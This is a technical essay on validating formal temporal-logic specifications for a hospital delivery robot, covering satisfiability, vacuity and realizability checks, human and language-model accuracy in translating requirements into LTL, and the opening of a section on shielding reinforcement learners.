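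Reading can also catch errors that a proof misses. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a human review of 300 programming problems with formal specifications. Reviewers compared each part of a specification with a description of the problem and found 12 of the 14 known specification errors. Nine of those 12 had survived a formal proof, because the proof concerned the wrong statement. The reviewers missed the other two, which attempts at proof revealed. However, the reviewers had a written description to compare against, and they didn't have to imagine long sequences of moves, because a program's specification relates inputs to outputs. It is also unknown how many errors escaped both methods. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some reason for concern, since a language model used in its audits flagged 80 of 161 reference specifications as faulty at least once, though some of these may be false alarms.

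No replication of, or published reply to, either STL experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have rarely tested claims that formal specifications are easy to understand. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of the 18,254 papers that mentioned explainability or interpretability included a human study.

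Some newer studies ask people to rate specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), for example, 17 participants rated how well specifications helped them understand a program. Such ratings can't replace a test of accuracy, since participants in the capture-the-flag experiment preferred a format that didn't make them more accurate. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a planned test in which software engineers and language models would read the same five specifications in two formal languages, but the test has no results yet.

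### What a signature is worth

Suppose one in ten specifications that reach an approver is faulty, and the approver judges both good and faulty ones correctly 65 percent of the time. About 5.6 percent of the approved specifications are then still faulty, so the review has cut the fault rate by less than half, and it has also rejected 35 percent of the good specifications. Real approvers may be better or worse than this, but an organization that relies on them should measure their accuracy, for instance by including specifications with known faults among those they review.

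Adding approvers has limited benefit because people tend to make mistakes on the same specifications. In the second experiment, only 32 percent of participants answered the hardest question correctly. A majority vote among three of them would have been right only about 24 percent of the time. Relying on the most confident approver wouldn't solve the problem either, because the experts were confident in their wrong answers.

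A better procedure would ask approvers to judge behavior instead of formulas. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs alongside the specification, or having people choose the valid specification from several so that they can't just say yes. Hurley and colleagues suggest using robustness to find runs that only just satisfy the rules, since the author is more likely to have overlooked these. On the grid, an approver who saw the robot drive into the person at step 7 could reject the specification without knowing any logic. These proposals are plausible, because people judge single traces fairly well, but neither group has tested them. The approval would also cover only the runs shown, so the record should include those runs and how they were selected, along with the signature.

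## Testing a formula before relying on it

The participants in these experiments worked largely without tools. An author with a computer can run several checks on a formula before trusting it. Most of them test whether some trace satisfies some formula.

Suppose a model of the delivery robot counts waiting parcels in a variable *queue*, which is either 0 or 1. The label *request* should be true whenever a parcel is waiting, but the author has defined it as *queue* > 1, so it is never true. The formula G(*request* → F *delivered*) therefore passes model checking, even though the robot in this model can leave a parcel waiting forever.

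### Satisfiability

A satisfiability checker looks for any trace that makes a formula true. It doesn't use a model, so the trace may be one the robot could never produce. *LTL Satisfiability Checking* recommends checking both the formula and its negation. The formula is wrong if either check finds no satisfying trace. If the formula has none, no system can meet the requirement, and if the negation has none, every trace satisfies the formula, so it requires nothing.

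People in the experiments wrote both unsatisfiable formulas and formulas that are always true. No trace satisfies ¬*red* U (*red* ∧ G ¬*red*), which was meant to express "exactly once", and the timed formula F≤30 (*fast* → G≤20 *fast*) is true whatever the vehicle does.

Requirements that are each satisfiable can also contradict one another. Suppose the robot must keep returning to its charger (GF *charging*), must eventually stay parked (FG *parked*), and must never charge while parked (G ¬(*charging* ∧ *parked*)). Any two of these are compatible, but no trace satisfies all three. As *LTLGuard* (2026) describes, a checker typically returns a satisfying trace if there is one, and otherwise an *unsatisfiable core*, a smaller set of requirements that contradict each other. In a document with a hundred requirements, the core might be just these three.

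This check would not catch most of the errors that Greenman and colleagues recorded. For example, if someone leaves the G out of G(*request* → F *delivered*), the resulting formula, *request* → F *delivered*, is satisfiable, and so is its negation.

### Vacuity

A formula may also hold in a model for a trivial reason. Engineers used to check for this by writing extra formulas by hand, for instance to test whether a trigger could occur. Beer and co-authors at IBM automated the check in 1997. They defined a formula as holding *vacuously* in a model if it holds and would still hold with one of its subformulas replaced by any other formula.

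A program can't try every possible replacement. But if the subformula occurs only once, it is enough to try the constant, *true* or *false*, that makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. For G(*request* → F *delivered*), this gives two new formulas:

| Replacement | New formula | Meaning if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| *delivered* becomes *false* | G ¬*request* | No request ever occurs |
| *request* becomes *true* | GF *delivered* | *delivered* keeps being true, with or without requests |

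If either new formula holds in the model, the original holds vacuously. In the example, G ¬*request* holds, which exposes the faulty label. The second formula, GF *delivered*, can expose a different fault. It holds if every run includes a handover and *delivered* stays true forever after the first one, in which case later requests have no effect on the result.

When the new formulas fail, their counterexamples also give the author traces to inspect, even though the original check passed. For example, a counterexample to G ¬*request* is a trace that contains a request, and since the original formula holds, a delivery follows.

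According to *LASA* (2025), a paper on hardware properties generated with language models, the whole check takes at most about as long as ordinary model checking times the length of the formula. If a subformula occurs several times, the problem can be much harder, because the constant that is strictest for one occurrence may not be strictest for another.

Vacuity checking catches the first mistake in the corridor example, the formula ¬(*person* ∧ *going*) without a G. Replacing *person* with *true* gives ¬*going*, which also holds because every run starts with the robot at the door. But the check can miss the same mistake when the trigger may be true in the first state. If some runs start with a request that the robot serves, and others contain neither a request nor a delivery, *request* → F *delivered* holds non-vacuously even though it doesn't cover later requests.

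Later papers often quote Beer and his co-authors as saying that about 20 percent of formulas hold trivially in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a trivial pass always points to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. The figure comes from one company's experience with early runs, so it isn't an error rate for finished specifications, and it may not apply to robots.

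The word "always" also seems too strong. *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, a later paper by Kupferman and Beer's co-author Ben-David, says that users find many vacuity results highly informative but regard others as meaningless. For example, "after a collision, the robot eventually calls for help" holds vacuously if the robot never collides, which is the desired behavior.

The same idea applies to single test runs. Dokhanchi and colleagues first rewrite the formula so that negations apply only to basic statements. They then call a run's success vacuous if the run still satisfies the formula after one occurrence of a basic statement is replaced with *false*. A log from a night without requests satisfies G(*request* → F *delivered*) even when *delivered* is replaced with *false*, so it is no evidence that the robot delivers.

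Some vacuity is detectable before a model exists. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* studies this for temporal formulas, and *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) studies it for requirements with time limits. In an example from the second paper, one requirement says that an assistance function must come on within 10 seconds if somebody has pressed a button for more than 5 seconds. Another forbids pressing the button for more than 3 seconds. A system can satisfy both, but only because the button is never pressed long enough to trigger the first.

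Post and colleagues checked more than 200 requirements from ten components in Bosch's automotive projects. They found no vacuity in eight components and one case in a ninth, while the tenth was too difficult for their program. This is far below 20 percent, but the two figures measure different things, because Post's check finds only vacuity that the requirements themselves force and can't detect a faulty label in a model. Post and colleagues also believe that manual reviews remove most vacuous requirements.

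### Reviewing accepted and rejected traces

A satisfiability checker can also generate examples for a person to review. A trace that satisfies the formula shows behavior it permits, and a trace that satisfies its negation shows behavior it forbids. People judge single traces fairly well, and a reviewer who reads them in plain language doesn't need to know any logic. The reviewer should record a verdict on each trace before learning whether the formula permits it, so that the formula can't influence the verdict.

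The choice of traces matters a great deal. Suppose the author means that every request leads to a delivery but has written *request* → F *delivered*:

| Trace | Verdict of the formula | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Request at the start, delivery two steps later | accept | accept |
| Request at the start, no delivery | reject | reject |
| No request and no delivery | accept | accept |
| First request at the second step, no delivery | accept | reject |

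A reviewer who sees only the first three traces will approve the formula. To get the fourth, the author can ask the checker for a trace that satisfies both the formula and ¬*request* ∧ F *request* ∧ G ¬*delivered*. But an author who thinks to do this probably already suspects the mistake. A standard set of cases is therefore useful for checking every response requirement. It can include a late trigger, a second trigger after the first response, and a response in the same step as the trigger. Some teaching tools instead choose traces by altering the formula to reflect known misconceptions.

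### Comparing two formulas

Another way to find informative traces is to have two people formalize the requirement independently. If their formulas are φ₁ and φ₂, a satisfiability checker can search for a trace that satisfies φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ or φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₁. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the checker returns a trace that satisfies only one of them.

For "the robot doesn't set off until it has permission", one author might write ¬*going* U *permission* and the other ¬*going* W *permission*. Every trace that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, but the checker finds a trace that satisfies only the second, in which permission never comes and the robot never moves. The authors then only have to decide whether that trace is acceptable, which is easier than debating the formulas.

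Agreement between two authors is weaker evidence than it seems that a formula is correct, because people tend to make the same errors. Researchers got 28 percent of their formulas wrong in the 2022 study. If two authors made errors independently at that rate, both would be wrong about 8 percent of the time, usually in different ways. In the follow-up study, however, 14 people made the same mistake with F when formalizing "exactly once", so any two of them would have agreed on a wrong formula.

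Writing the second version in another notation may reduce this risk. *Plausibility Checking of Formal Business Process Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa, Tran and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which the person writing the formula also describes the requirement in EPL, the event-stream language from the Vienna experiments. A program then generates many finite traces, evaluates both descriptions on each, and reports any disagreement.

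The method exposed an error in Dwyer's pattern catalog. The catalog's template for precedence after an event can express the rule that once a shift has started, the robot needs permission before it sets off:

G ¬*start* ∨ F(*start* ∧ (¬*going* W *permission*))

Suppose a shift starts, the robot sets off without permission, another shift starts, and the trace ends. This trace breaks the rule because the scope begins at the first start. The formula is still true, because F can refer to the second start, after which the robot doesn't move. The same misreading of F led to the wrong formulas for "exactly once", which suggests that experts' published templates can contain the same errors as students' answers. Czepa and colleagues replace the part containing F with ¬*start* U (*start* ∧ (¬*going* W *permission*)), which can refer only to the first start.

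Comparing the two descriptions covers only the traces that the program generates, so it can't prove that the descriptions are equivalent. If the author has misunderstood the requirement, both descriptions will probably contain the misunderstanding.

### Realizability

Some requirements are satisfiable, but no robot can guarantee them. For example, ¬*going* U ¬*person* is true if the robot waits and the person leaves, but the robot can't make the person leave. *Realizability* checking tests whether a system interacting with its environment could guarantee the requirements. Rozier and Vardi describe this check as stronger than looking for vacuity in the requirements alone but very computationally demanding, and they recommend satisfiability checking instead.

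The program takes a formula and a division of its propositions into those the environment controls, such as *person*, and those the agent controls, such as *going*. It treats the formula as a game in which, at each step, the environment sets its propositions and then the agent sets its own. The agent wins if the resulting trace satisfies the formula. If the agent has a strategy that always wins, the program returns it. If not, the program can return a strategy for the environment, which in this case is to have the person never leave.

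Realizability checking also finds requirements that depend on knowing the future. G(*going* ↔ X ¬*person*) requires the robot to be moving exactly when the corridor will be clear at the next step. Many traces satisfy this formula, but no robot can ensure it, because the person can enter the corridor just after the robot moves or stay out of it just after the robot stops.

An author can weaken such a requirement, for example by replacing U with W, or add an assumption about the environment. An assumption is risky if the agent can influence whether it is true. For instance, a robot that can block the exit can satisfy "if the person leaves, the robot delivers" by trapping the person in the corridor.

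A realizable specification may still be too weak. A robot can satisfy G ¬(*person* ∧ *going*) by never moving. If the program returns that strategy, the author may notice that the specification doesn't require any deliveries. The division of propositions also doesn't encode physical constraints. Unless the author adds the rule that the robot must cross the corridor before it can deliver, a strategy may set *delivered* to true at the door. For LTL in general, the check can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so large specifications may be impractical to check.

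### Planting faults in the model

Vacuity checking changes only the formula, while fault planting changes the model. The author adds a fault that clearly violates the requirement, then runs the model checker again. If the formula still holds, it doesn't detect that fault. A related measure, *coverage*, describes which parts of a model affect the result. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (2015) names vacuity and coverage as the two techniques for finding mismatches between a model and a formula, since model checking isn't designed to show why a property holds.

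Planting a fault in the model can expose errors that the earlier checks miss. The formula F *delivered* → (¬*collided* U *delivered*) was meant to forbid collisions before delivery. The formula and its negation are both satisfiable, and the formula holds non-vacuously in the first corridor model. But it still holds if the author changes the robot so that it always drives into an occupied corridor and collides there, and a formula meant to prevent collisions should fail in that model.

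The check covers only the faults that someone thought to plant. It also doesn't catch formulas that are too strict. For example, a formula that forbids the robot to move would detect every fault involving a collision, but it would also reject every useful robot.

### Which checks expose the faulty label

For the model in which *request* is never true, the checks give these results:

| Check | Result | Exposes the fault? |
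|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | The formula and its negation are both satisfiable | No |
| Vacuity in the model | G ¬*request* also holds | Yes |
| Traces generated from the formula | All verdicts are as intended | No |
| Traces generated from the model | *request* is false even when a parcel is waiting | Yes, if the reviewer notices |
| Comparison with a second formula | The two formulas are equivalent | No |
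| Realizability | A robot could serve every request | No |
| Planted fault: the robot never delivers | The formula still holds | Yes |

The formula is correct, so only checks that use the model can expose the problem. The quickest is to check whether *request* can ever be true, which is written in PRISM as `E [ F "request" ]`. An author can run this query for every trigger in a specification.

### Simple checks for probabilistic properties

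For an MDP, the author should compute both Pmin and Pmax for the triggers and the requirement. In the example, both values of F *request* are 0, so no scheduler ever produces a request. If Pmin and Pmax are equal for an event that should depend on the robot's choices, the model is probably missing some of those choices.

A probabilistic formula can also hold *almost* vacuously. For example, P≥0.99 [G(*request* → F≤5 *delivered*)] holds for a robot that never delivers anything if the probability that a request ever occurs is at most 0.01. Replacing *delivered* with *false* reveals this, because the formula reduces to P≥0.99 [G ¬*request*], which also holds. If even rare requests matter, the author can apply the probability bound to each request instead.

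The author can also test limiting cases with known answers. In the PRISM model of the corridor, the robot starts at an occupied door and collides with probability 0.2 if it enters. If the author sets this probability to 1, Pmax of a collision should be 1. The result is still 0.01 if the command is missing, because the robot then can't enter an occupied corridor, and 0 if the label is wrong, so the test exposes both mistakes.

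A limiting case can also show that a bound applies to the wrong thing. Suppose the robot serves each request in time with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and a shift has 1,000 requests. Its chance of serving them all in time is below two in a billion. If a formula meant to cover the whole shift still holds in this case, its bound must apply to each request separately.

Finally, the author can vary the uncertain parameters. If the person leaves the corridor with probability *y* per step, a robot that waits one step and then goes collides with probability 0.2 − 0.19*y*. At the estimated *y* of 0.3, this is 0.143, which is within a limit of 0.15, but the robot exceeds the limit if *y* is below about 0.263. If the estimate comes from 30 departures in 100 independent observations, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for *y* is about 0.21 to 0.40, so the data are not enough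 to tell whether the robot meets the limit. It is also a warning sign if the result doesn't change when a relevant parameter does.

*Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012) proposes a probabilistic counterpart to satisfiability checking, which searches for a small Markov chain that satisfies a formula. If the requirement should need a complicated system but a tiny chain satisfies it, the formula probably has a loophole. In the paper's example, a network meets most of its specification by failing again immediately after each repair. Similarly, a two-state robot that alternates between broken and working satisfies "whenever it is broken, it works again within five steps with probability at least 0.99", although it is broken half the time. The search became slow as the number of states grew but worked well on long formulas. That suits this use because loopholes of this kind need few states.

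### Understanding a counterexample

Many of these checks return a trace, which the person who wrote the formula then has to interpret. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem among automotive engineers at Bosch. The study first surveyed 41 engineers with some knowledge of formal methods, and 30 of them found it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent formal specifications.

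Thirteen engineers then took part in an experiment. In each task, the requirements on a system's components should have together guaranteed the requirement on the whole system but didn't, and the engineers had to find the inconsistent requirements. In the first task, they worked with a model checker's raw output for an airbag system. They then watched a video about a tool that explains counterexamples, and within fifteen days they used its output for a power steering system.

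The tool translates the violated requirements into structured English, names the components they belong to, and highlights the states and variables where the error appears. For the steering system, it reported that the main control channel was passive in the third state, where it should have been in charge under the requirement.

| Result | Raw output, airbag | Explanation, steering |
|---|---|---|
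| Identified all inconsistent specifications | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Identified some of them | 1 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Identified both inconsistent components | 8 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Found the output easy to understand | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

With the explanation, 11 engineers also gave the correct reason for the inconsistency, and nine proposed a correct fix.

The results are encouraging but don't establish how much the explanations helped. The study had no control group, so practice on the first task may explain some of the improvement. Even if nobody did worse on the second task, an exact test of the change from 4 to 9 gives a *p*-value of about 0.06. The engineers also knew that colleagues had developed the tool, which may have made their opinions more favorable, though they answered anonymously. On the other hand, most of them found the steering system difficult and the airbag system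 easy. The researchers had also highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output, which made the first task easier than it would be in practice.

When Kaleeswaran and colleagues asked whether the engineers would use the tool in their own projects, only four of the nine who gave an opinion were positive. The main objection was that it didn't fit their existing processes and software.

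### Deciding what the result means

Even a clear explanation doesn't show what to change. One engineer in the Bosch survey described the key question as "whether the model or the specification is wrong". Every check leaves a similar question for someone who knows what was intended. An unsatisfiable core doesn't show which requirement to give up, and a trace that separates two formulas doesn't show which is right. If a formula holds despite a planted fault, somebody has to decide whether the fault violates the requirement.

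A specification can also pass every check and still be wrong. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to keep at least a meter away from people, but the author, working from incomplete instructions, has formalized only that it must not move through an occupied corridor. G ¬(*person* ∧ *going*) is satisfiable, realizable and non-vacuous, and a robot that ignores the person sensor violates it. A second author given the same instructions would write the same formula. Only someone who knows about the one-meter rule can notice that it is missing.

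The person who asked for the requirement should describe some acceptable and unacceptable runs before anyone writes the formula. The formula's author can then test it against those runs, and repeat the test whenever the formula, the labels or the model changes.

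## Translating requirements into formulas with language models

Language models can also write formulas. Earlier translation programs relied on fixed grammar rules and accepted only certain kinds of sentences. A large language model accepts ordinary English and almost always returns something that looks like a formula, so the hard part is checking whether the formula is correct.

### From a sentence to a formula

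Suppose the requirement is "Every request leads to a delivery." Most translation systems go through some version of these steps:

1. Someone defines the propositions, such as *request* and *delivered*, or the model proposes them.
2. The model generates a formula, often after reading a few worked examples in its instructions.
3. A parser checks that the formula is legal LTL.
4. A satisfiability checker rejects formulas that no trace satisfies or that every trace satisfies.
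5. If a check fails, the system repairs the formula or returns the error message to the model.
6. The user confirms or corrects the result.

To measure accuracy, researchers replace the last step with a test of whether the formula is equivalent to a *reference formula* they already have. Users in practice have no reference formula, because if they did, they wouldn't need the translation.

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) introduced the interactive approach, in which the model lists fragments of the sentence and shows how it translated each into part of the formula. If it has translated "leads to a delivery" as *delivered* without an F, the user can correct that translation instead of rewriting the whole formula. On 36 difficult sentences, Codex, an early OpenAI model, produced the expert's formula 44 percent of the time unaided and 86 percent after corrections. GPT-3.5 improved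 from 33 to 58 percent. Both models are long out of date, and the gain depends on a user who can recognize a wrong translation.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to turn the formula back into an English sentence, which the user approves before a program builds a controller. Because no language model writes this sentence, it follows the formula's structure exactly, but it can still mislead. The rules render φ U ψ as "φ holds until ψ holds", and many students in the LTL surveys believed that such a formula could be true even if ψ never held. A user with that misconception will approve U where the requirement needs W.

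*LTLGuard* targets small models that a company can run on its own computers, so that confidential requirements stay there. It adds similar sentences and their known formulas to the prompt, restricts the model's output to legal LTL, and checks the whole set of requirements for contradictions. In one test, the requirements were that every request must be granted, that no request shall be granted, and that some request will be made. The model translated the second as G ¬*request*. The three requirements do conflict, but the checker traced the conflict to G ¬*request* and F *request*. The English sentences behind those two formulas are compatible, which revealed the mistranslation.

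### Legal, equivalent and intended

The table shows four possible translations of "The robot never moves through an occupied corridor", with G ¬(*person* ∧ *going*) as the reference.

| Translation | Legal LTL | Satisfiable and not always true | Equivalent to the reference | Implies the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬(*person* ∧ | no | – | – | – |
| ¬(*person* ∧ *going*) | yes | yes | no | no |
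| G ¬*going* | yes | yes | no | yes |
| G(*person* → ¬*going*) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A system can do well on the first two tests and badly on the third. For *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 180,000 requirements paired with formulas, from 13 fields such as aerospace and medical devices. They rewarded it during training for formulas that were legal and could be both satisfied and violated. On new requirements, 93.7 percent of its outputs were legal, but only 27.8 percent were equivalent to the reference. The automatic checks caught 28.4 percent of the wrong outputs. The paper's tables give different counts of the formulas that passed every check, but by either count, about two thirds of them were not equivalent to the reference.

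Requiring a translation to be equivalent to the reference formula can be stricter than necessary. A robot that satisfies a formula also satisfies everything the formula implies, so a translation that is too strict still rules out the forbidden behavior. In *NL2RCtrl*, Bayat and Jungers (2026) therefore count a translation as correct if it implies the reference. They had DeepSeek V4 Pro translate instructions for a vehicle, and a program built controllers from the results. The program built a controller from a formula that wasn't equivalent to the reference in 34.5 percent of cases, but from one that didn't imply the reference in only 22.7 percent. The drawback of this measure, shown in the third row of the table, is that it would accept a robot that never moves.

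None of these tests checks whether a translation matches what the requirement's author intended. If the person who wrote the reference formula misunderstood the requirement, a translation equivalent to that formula is wrong too.

### How accurate recent models are

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 sentences from real software documents and judged the translations by hand, using their own formulas only as guides. The other studies in the table tested whether each translation was equivalent to a reference formula.

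| Study | Sentences | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LTLGuard* | 70 common requirements and rewordings | Qwen2.5-14B alone | 69% |
| | | Qwen2.5-14B with the best combination of aids | 79% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Requirements from 13 fields | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 15% |
| | | Their own system | 28% |
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences made from random formulas | Claude Opus 4.7, with examples | 69% |
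| | | GPT-5.5, with examples | 67% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 sentences from software documents | GPT 5.2, with examples | 83% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.5, with examples | 75% |

The rows mainly show how much the result depends on the sentences being translated. They don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do, because Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by October 2026.

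The 5,900-sentence benchmark shows most clearly what makes translation hard. Bayat and colleagues generated random formulas with Spot, turned them into stiff English using fixed rules, and had three language models reword the sentences. The largest formula has 80 operators and propositions, and some formulas nest temporal operators nine deep. Without examples in the prompt, success rates ranged from 44.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 67.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

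The models were less likely to translate a requirement correctly as its formula became more complex. The best predictor was the size of the formula's Büchi automaton. The regression implies that an increase of one standard deviation in this size cut the odds of a correct translation by about 56 percent, with the other measures held fixed. The corresponding reductions were about 35 percent for the formula's length and 23 percent for its nesting depth. The length of the English sentence had a clear effect for only one of the five models, so a short requirement isn't necessarily easy to translate.

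People rarely write formulas like these random ones. Response, universality and absence made up 80 percent of the specifications in Dwyer's survey, so the overall success rate is a poor guide to performance on typical requirements. Some errors also came from the sentences themselves. The researchers reviewed the rewordings that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29 percent of all rewordings, which raised average success by 9 to 11 percentage points. Because they reviewed only failures, their corrections could raise the scores but not lower them.

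When Bayat and colleagues turned the sentences into instructions for a robot moving between colored regions, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell to 48 percent. The later steps were far more reliable: 97 percent of the correct translations that the synthesis program supported led to a working controller, and every such controller satisfied its formula. A controller built from a wrong translation would also be guaranteed to satisfy its formula.

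### Which mistakes models make

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed their automatic checks. In 41, an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, as when (*p* U *q*) → *r* replaces *p* U (*q* → *r*). Another 28 confused until with weak until or a related operator. Most of the rest had wrong propositions or misapplied their definitions.

In the study by Newcomb and Ochoa, the models also had to choose the propositions. Six models translated each of the 15 sentences five times, and about a quarter of the 450 formulas were wrong. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a proposition badly (29), for instance by combining several conditions in a single proposition. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system broke the requirement.

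Two of the sentences accounted for about 40 percent of the wrong formulas. One permits manual override of a system except under two named conditions. A similar rule for the delivery robot would be "Manual override is permitted except while a person is in the corridor." With *override* for "manual override is permitted", the models' typical mistake corresponds to

G(¬*person* → *override*)

This formula allows override while a person is in the corridor, which the original sentence prohibits. The implication should go in the other direction, G(*override* → ¬*person*). Only about 5 of the 30 translations of the original sentence were correct. The wrong formula is satisfiable and not always true, so the usual automatic checks would accept it. An author could expose the error by planting a fault in the model so that it permits override while someone is in the corridor.

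The other difficult sentence allows only the user who started a call to talk, while all others may only listen. About 8 of 30 translations were right, and many formulas covered only the talking or only the listening. All 30 translations were right for a sentence about retrying a failed call setup until one of several events occurs. The researchers had rated that sentence as hard, but its wording follows the structure of the formula.

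These results come from a small sample graded by humans. The paper's explanation of *a* U *b* omits the requirement that *b* eventually become true, so the graders may have missed some errors involving the until operator.

The models' error rates can't be compared directly with the 2022 survey, in which 28 percent of the formulas researchers wrote were wrong. The survey used short sentences about colored lights and supplied the propositions, whereas the models in this study worked from software documents and chose their own propositions. The benchmark by Bayat and colleagues also supplied propositions and tested equivalence, but its formulas were often much more complex. A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentences and grade their formulas the same way.

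### When the English has more than one meaning

Testing equivalence is exact, but it can't show that the reference is the only reasonable reading of a sentence. *LTLGuard* gives the example "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The reference applies whenever *a* and *b* are not both true, but the sentence could also mean that the rule applies only when both are false. For the delivery robot, only the first reading of "when the corridor and the ward are not clear" covers a blocked corridor with a clear ward.

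Scores depend on which reading of a sentence counts as correct. On the 36 difficult sentences from *nl2spec*, *LTLGuard* matched the reference for 18, or 23 when its developers also accepted other plausible readings. It matched the reference for 27 when it could look up examples that closely resembled many of the sentences. When the developers changed the formula stored with a matching example, the system's answer changed too. A high score may therefore partly reflect knowledge of a benchmark's conventions.

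Conventions also differ between studies. For "After p, always q", the expected formula in *LTLGuard* is G(*p* → G *q*), which applies whenever *p* becomes true. The prompt used by Bayat and colleagues contains a very similar sentence, which requires *q* to hold always "from that point on" if *p* holds. The answer given in the prompt is *p* → G *q*, which applies only if *p* is true at the start. A model that consistently follows one convention will lose points under the other. Omitting the outer G was the most common error in formulas written by people, but this reference formula omits it deliberately. Bayat and Jungers reduce the problem by telling the model which English words require a G.

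If an ambiguity remains, the system can show the user a trace that satisfies one candidate formula but not the other. It can also try to satisfy several readings at once. Bayat and Jungers query the model ten times, group equivalent formulas, rank the groups by frequency, and join the top ones with ∧. If some answers are *request* → F *delivered* and others are G(*request* → F *delivered*), the combined formula is equivalent to the one with G, so the answers that omit G don't weaken it. But if the answers are ¬*going* U ¬*person* and ¬*going* W ¬*person*, the combined formula is equivalent to the one with U, which the robot can't guarantee, so the system issues no controller.

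Bayat and Jungers use 300 specifications with known references to decide how many groups to join. Their method limits the probability that the system issues a controller that violates the reference. With a limit of 15 percent, the system joined up to three groups and issued controllers for 84.6 percent of the test requirements. For 13.5 percent of all requirements, it issued a controller whose formula didn't imply the reference. That is about 16 percent of the controllers issued, which is above 15 percent because the limit applies to all requirements, including those for which the system issues nothing. With a limit of 10 percent, it never issued a controller.

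The guarantee assumes that new requirements resemble the 300 used to set up the method, and that their reference formulas express what users want. Querying the model more times also has limited benefit. The conjunction of all the different formulas from ten queries was satisfiable and implied the reference for only 82 percent of the requirements. In most of the remaining cases, the conjunction still allowed behavior that the reference forbids.

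### Branching, strategic and probabilistic logics

LTL has received more attention than other logics. For CTL, Newcomb and Ochoa cite NL2CTL, a system that reached 46.4 percent accuracy after training on synthetic examples, compared with 2 percent for prompting a language model without such training. NL2CTL is based on T5, which is older and much smaller than current language models, so these figures may not reflect what is now possible.

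*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) expresses what agents can achieve whatever the others do. ⟨⟨*robot*⟩⟩ F *delivered* means that the robot has a strategy that guarantees a delivery. The CTL formula EF *delivered* can't express this. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,100 expert-written examples of translations into ATL and its extension ATL*. On 218 test sentences, GPT-5.4 reached 85.6 percent accuracy with examples in the prompt. Training on such examples raised a seven-billion-parameter model from 46.3 to 84.4 percent, statistically tied with GPT-5.4.

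Some sentences in this dataset have two readings, and a correct answer must include a formula for each. "Every robot can guarantee that there is no collision" may mean that each robot can do so alone or that the robots can do so together. If two robots share a narrow corridor and neither can dodge the other, only the second reading is true. On the 31 test sentences of this kind, GPT-5.4 scored 68 percent and the smaller model 63 percent.

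Aruta and colleagues used another language model to grade any answer that didn't match the reference exactly, since a correct formula may name the propositions differently. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with human experts on 82 percent of 598 answers, a sample that overrepresented disputed cases. GPT-5.4 agreed on only 57 percent, largely because it rejected answers over harmless differences in names. If GPT-5.4 had been the grader, its own translations would have scored 63 percent instead of 86. The translation scores therefore depend heavily on the grader and aren't comparable with the LTL results.

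*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) takes a more cautious approach to probabilistic requirements by extending FRET, a tool for writing requirements in restricted English. The user rewrites the requirement in that form, and templates turn it into a PCTL* formula in PRISM's notation. The developers tested the templates on randomly generated models by comparing PRISM's results with those of a separate program. This tests whether the formula matches the restricted sentence, but the user still has to make sure the sentence expresses the intended requirement.

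The LTL benchmarks contain no probability bounds, so they don't show whether a language model would distinguish a bound on each request from a bound on a whole shift, or a claim about some scheduler from a claim about all schedulers. If a language model also writes the PRISM model, comparing the formula with a reference formula won't reveal mistakes such as the missing command or the outdated label in the corridor model.

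## Shielding: enforcing a specification on a reinforcement learner

A reinforcement learner tries out actions to see what they do, so it can cause accidents during training, before there is a trained policy to check. A *shield* checks each action against a specification before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that would violate it. The shield enforces the specification as written, so a mistake in the specification changes which actions the agent can take.

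### From a formula to a list of permitted actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to reinforcement learning. Applied to the formula G ¬*collided* and the first corridor model, their construction works like this:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton that reads the run step by step. It stays in a safe state until it reads *collided*, then moves to an unsafe state for good.
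2. The designer supplies an *abstraction* of the environment, a finite model that must allow everything the real environment can do. It needs no probabilities.
3. The program combines the two into a game between the environment and the agent. The agent wins if the automaton never leaves its safe state.
4. The program computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which the agent can always win. It starts with all safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force the run out of the remaining set.
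5. In each state, the shield permits only the actions that keep the run in the winning region whatever the environment does.

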